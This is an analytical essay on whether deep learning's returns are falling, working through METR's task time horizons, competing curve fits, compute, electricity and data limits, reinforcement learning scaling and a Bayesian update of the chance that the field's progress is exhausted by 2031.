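The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled engineers to do software tasks and times them, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. If a task takes people time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the chance of success is

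$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged this exponential reading in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic S-curve by release date to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Growth on the fitted curve stopped speeding up and began to slow on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2.3 hours, so this curve's ceiling can't be much above 4.5 hours.

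They also fitted a second model, which gives the slowdown a cause. It treats a system's horizon as a product of two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ the ability of the base language model and $r$ the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. $b$ and $r$ follow separate S-curves. The curve for $b$ reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for $r$ was projected to reach its own on June 6, 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

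The multiplication explains how a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. Suppose two parts each improve by 50% per year. Together they improve the total by 125% per year. When one part stops improving, the total still grows by 50% per year, and when both have stopped, the total stops growing. Ge and colleagues prove that, with any number of parts, the growth rate steps down as each part flattens. On this account, laboratories have to keep finding new parts to maintain the earlier growth rate.

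Later models didn't follow either curve.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is above the first curve's ceiling. Opus 4.5 was already slightly above that ceiling, but the paper's data didn't include it, although METR had published its score seven weeks earlier. The paper's second model fit the evidence for a little longer. At METR's old doubling rate, the record would have reached about seven hours by July 2026. Since a logistic curve at most doubles after its bend, the plateau would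 have been at roughly 15 hours, which is less than half of a 40-hour working week.

The last result comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

Ge and colleagues fitted the first curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon rather than its logarithm, which was part of the problem because it gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 190 to the total squared error, while predicting zero instead of GPT-4's four minutes adds 16. The bend in the curve therefore depended on a handful of models from 2025. METR had rejected logistic fits because the early part of an S-curve provides so little information about its ceiling.

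Ge and colleagues said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. They mainly wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their failed dates don't refute the two-part account as an explanation of the past, since reasoning may well have taken over from a slowing base. But the fit couldn't find the ceiling of a part that was still growing.

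### How much the task lengths can show

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. The reanalysis allows a curve and finds that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curved model predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's.

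This matters for anyone using task lengths to detect exhaustion, because the horizon can jump on a flat stretch while the underlying ability barely improves, and can stall on a steep stretch while ability keeps rising. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows which kind of stretch lies beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data they studied. The leading models have just reached that length.

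They don't dispute the exponential growth so far. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. A forecaster could use the scores to measure returns per doubling of inputs. The scale has no natural zero or unit, but this doesn't affect whether returns have halved.

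Other checks show that the growth rate of the horizons is much more certain than their length in hours. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. In March, it said that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any figure from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. An error that size would mislead someone who wanted to know what AI can do today, but would hardly affect a five-year forecast of returns. The doubling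 time might still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

### Computing power, electricity and data to 2030

A trend can hold for years even as its inputs approach a shortage, so we should check the supply of inputs separately. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* how large a training run each input would allow by the end of the decade. Its central estimates were about $2 \times 10^{29}$ calculations for electricity, $9 \times 10^{29}$ for chips and $2 \times 10^{30}$ for data, each with a range of more than tenfold. By these estimates, electricity is the tightest limit. The largest training runs had grown about fourfold per year. If they kept growing at that rate from $10^{26}$ calculations in 2025, they would reach the electricity limit after about five and a half years, around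 the end of 2030.

David Owen's 2025 report for Epoch AI, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, also concluded that scaling could probably continue until 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue has kept pace so far. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 it covers. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, are more cautious. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) forecasts slower growth in both training compute and human research staff.

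Developers may run short of human writing before they run short of electricity. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. The higher limit for data in Epoch AI's other study also counts images, video and audio, but it's less certain that these can replace human writing.

These shortages would affect the eras differently. If electricity limits the size of training runs, AI progress slows in calendar time, but each doubling of inputs still improves models as much as before, so no era has ended by the test of returns per doubling. An electricity shortage might even lead to displacement, because laboratories would have a stronger reason to switch to a design that needs less computing power. If models run out of new text to train on, extra computing power improves them less. That would exhaust pretraining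 on human text, but not necessarily the transformer, which developers now also train on tasks that a program can check.

### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The input most likely to have run short first is room to expand reinforcement learning cheaply, which Epoch AI's 2024 study didn't cover. When reasoning models were new, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the computing power for training. If that share is 1%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the cost of training by 9%. Once the share reaches half, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed this out in May 2025, in *How far can reasoning models scale?* OpenAI had used about ten times as much computing power to train its reasoning model o3 as it had used for o1. Josh You expected that growth at that pace could last only about another year before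 reinforcement learning caught up with the rest of training, after which it would have to slow to the general rate of about fourfold per year.

Several researchers also found signs of limits in reinforcement learning itself. Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a model needs roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve as much as it does from thinking 100 times as long. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The models did better after it when given one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 hours of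 chip time and found that results followed an S-curve. They could predict a large run's score from its early part. But the ceiling differed between training recipes, so a run may level off because its recipe has reached its limit, even if reinforcement learning could still improve the model with a different recipe.

Whether these returns are falling also depends on the choice of measure. Ge and colleagues cite work by Akshit Sinha and co-authors, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, on tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete half the time is

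$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

At 98% accuracy per step, $H$ is 34 steps. At 99% it is 69, and at 99.5% it is 138. The second improvement in accuracy is half the size of the first, but both double the length of task the model can finish. Returns therefore appear to halve each time if a forecaster tracks accuracy, but hold steady if they track the logarithm of task length. The forecaster has to choose a measure before looking at the data, and task length is closer to what matters for a forecast of automated research.

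The cheap expansion of reinforcement learning ended around the middle of 2026, if You's timing was right. METR's November figures show no slowdown, though they may be too early to show one. Of the three eras, the reasoning-model era still faces the nearest identifiable limit. That limit has a mechanism and a rough date, but it applies to how fast developers can add inputs.

### The case that returns are falling

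Ilya Sutskever, who helped create the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the most influential version of this case. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. His main evidence was that models do very well on tests but make basic mistakes in use, which he attributed to models generalizing much worse than people.

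A few days later, Sutskever clarified on social media that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, though something important would still be missing. His claim is about how far deep learning's present methods can go, and it is compatible with steady returns for the next five years. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on new ideas.

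Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that networks trained only on patterns would remain unreliable and that AI needed to combine them with the explicit rules of symbolic AI. In November 2024 he wrote that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year after the first claim, and o1-preview two months before the second. Marcus replies that newer systems improved partly because developers gave them tools such as code interpreters, and that this is the combination he asked for. If he's right, deep learning's era is ending as it becomes part of a hybrid approach. Even so, returns would have held up, and a forecaster interested in automated research would have been badly wrong to expect progress to stall.

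Stronger evidence comes from work that a program can't easily grade. In METR's November update, for example, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

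*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside two laboratories. Naam converted the leading models' benchmark scores into METR's units and got an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. OpenAI's data on its own research work implied a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's implied about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

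The gap in levels is weak evidence about returns, since a model can be far worse at messy work and still be improving steadily. The slow growth is more important, because falling returns would look like this from inside a laboratory. But four months is a short period, and employees may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. Naam also compares real work with an extrapolation from benchmark scores, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. His evidence is still a good reason to doubt that current returns on checkable tasks apply to all of AI research.

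### Results from late 2026

The strongest evidence that deep learning is still improving comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to resist memorization. It puts a model into small game-like environments without telling it the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Sutskever's complaint was about generalization, and ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few public tests aimed at it. Eight months of progress on one benchmark can't show that models now generalize as well as people, but that progress would be unlikely if deep learning had stopped improving at unfamiliar problems.

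Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In March 2025 he also predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the models would all keep working through 2028, and he reports that so far they have.

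At least one forecast was too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that in 2025, progress on the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. And a forecast can be too low because inputs grew faster than expected, even if returns didn't change. Todd's scoring is therefore better evidence against claims that AI has stalled than for any particular return per doubling.

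METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the study closest to the question, but it is also the hardest to check. Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no strong diminishing returns.

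Doubling the pace of progress doesn't double returns, because the inputs have grown faster too. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Suppose that computing power and research labor count equally, that computing power grows fourfold per year, and that research staff used to grow by 50% per year. Combined inputs then used to double 1.3 times per year. Adding a tenfold speed-up of labor within a single year raises that to almost 3 doublings. If progress is twice as fast but inputs double 2.3 times as often, each doubling yields about 13% less progress than before.

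A fall of 13% is far less than the halving that would count as exhaustion, and it is probably an upper estimate, since some of the speed-up must have come earlier. Cotra's tenfold figure also comes from a model with built-in assumptions about returns, although Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a smaller but more reliable figure from a controlled experiment. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a training program as much as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight. The experiment covered only one task and compared two AI models with each other.

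### Limits that experts called too early

Sutskever and You know the field well, so it is worth asking how well experts have done when they called a limit in the past. Rebecca Henderson's 1995 study *Of life cycles real and imaginary* examined optical lithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips. Its engineers repeatedly predicted that the method was about to reach a physical limit, and firms spent heavily on X-rays and electron beams to replace it. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

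$$R = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and $k$ depends on the chemicals and the printing process. A machine of the late 1970s, with a wavelength of 436 nanometers, an aperture of 0.28 and $k$ of about 0.8, could print features of about 1,250 nanometers.

The formula was right, but engineers assumed fixed values for several quantities that later improved. By the 2010s, manufacturers used a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and water between the lens and the chip had raised the aperture to 1.35. With $k$ at 0.28, the same formula gives 40 nanometers, about a thirtieth of the earlier figure. Henderson attributes the technology's long survival to unexpected progress in components and complementary technologies, and to changes in what users needed. A limit for AI that assumes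 today's chips, training data and training methods could be wrong for the same reason.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, has a similar history. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast covered only ten years. Engineers predicted its end for decades, each time pointing to a real obstacle, while the industry kept doubling the count about every two years.

Chip makers reached one predicted limit at about the expected time. They had raised clock speeds by shrinking transistors and lowering their voltage together. In the mid-2000s they could no longer lower the voltage without too much current leaking, and faster chips would have overheated. According to the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, the performance of a single processor had been rising by about 50% per year and then slowed to less than half that rate. Manufacturers put several processors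 on each chip, and total computing power continued to grow. If gains from pretraining alone have flattened while progress continues through reasoning, AI has already gone through a similar change.

These cases don't give a reliable error rate. People remember the predicted limits that failed because the failures were surprising, while an expert who correctly said in 1938 that propellers were near their limit would be easily forgotten. The cases do suggest asking whether a proposed limit depends on parts that engineers can change.

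### Moving a 19% estimate

The effect of all this on a forecast is easiest to see with a number. A mixture of short-lived and long-lived classes of technology gave deep learning a 19% chance of ending within five years. The evidence here concerns returns, so take the 19% as the chance of exhaustion by the end of 2031. In odds, it is 0.19 to 0.81, or 0.235. To update it, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

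$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{exhaustion by 2031})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no exhaustion by 2031})}$$

Returns show no clear slowdown at the end of 2026. How much this lowers the estimate depends on how long before the end a slowdown would become visible. Suppose it becomes visible two years ahead, forecasters notice it 70% of the time, and they see a false one 15% of the time. If exhaustion is coming within five years and is equally likely in each year, there is a 40% chance that a slowdown is already visible. The chance of forecasters seeing no slowdown is then $0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.63$, compared with 0.85 if exhaustion isn't coming in that period. The ratio of these two chances is 0.74, which lowers the estimate to 15%.

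| Warning comes | Estimate if there is no slowdown now | Estimate if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 17% | 29% |
| 2 years ahead | 15% | 37% |
| 5 years ahead | 8% | 52% |

Evidence of strong returns changes the estimate less than evidence of weak returns would, because a forecaster should expect strong returns in 2026 even if deep learning stops producing gains in 2030. Error rates in speech recognition were flat for about six years before deep networks arrived, but nobody has measured how much earlier the field's returns began to decline.

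We can treat an expert's announcement of a limit the same way. Suppose experts would announce one 80% of the time if exhaustion were coming and 40% of the time if it weren't. An announcement would then raise the estimate from 19% to only 32%. If the false alarm rate were 5%, it would raise the estimate to 79%. The history of lithography and Moore's law is a reason to assume a false alarm rate closer to 40%, unless the expert can identify a limit that engineers can't overcome and a date for reaching it.

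The acceleration at Anthropic raises the chance of exhaustion if the length of an era depends on the amount of progress made rather than the number of years passed. At twice the old pace, the next five years contain ten years' worth of progress, and the same mixture of classes gives a 33% chance of exhaustion over those five years. Applying the 0.74 for the lack of a slowdown lowers this to 26%. With METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, the result ranges from 18% to 36%.

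The same run of fast progress can justify lowering the estimate from 19% to 15% or raising it to 26%, depending on whether deep learning's age should be counted in years or in the work people and machines put into it. The 26% figure also assumes that the whole field is moving at Anthropic's pace and will keep that pace for five years. An electricity shortage around 2030 would make that less likely and bring the estimate back toward 15%.
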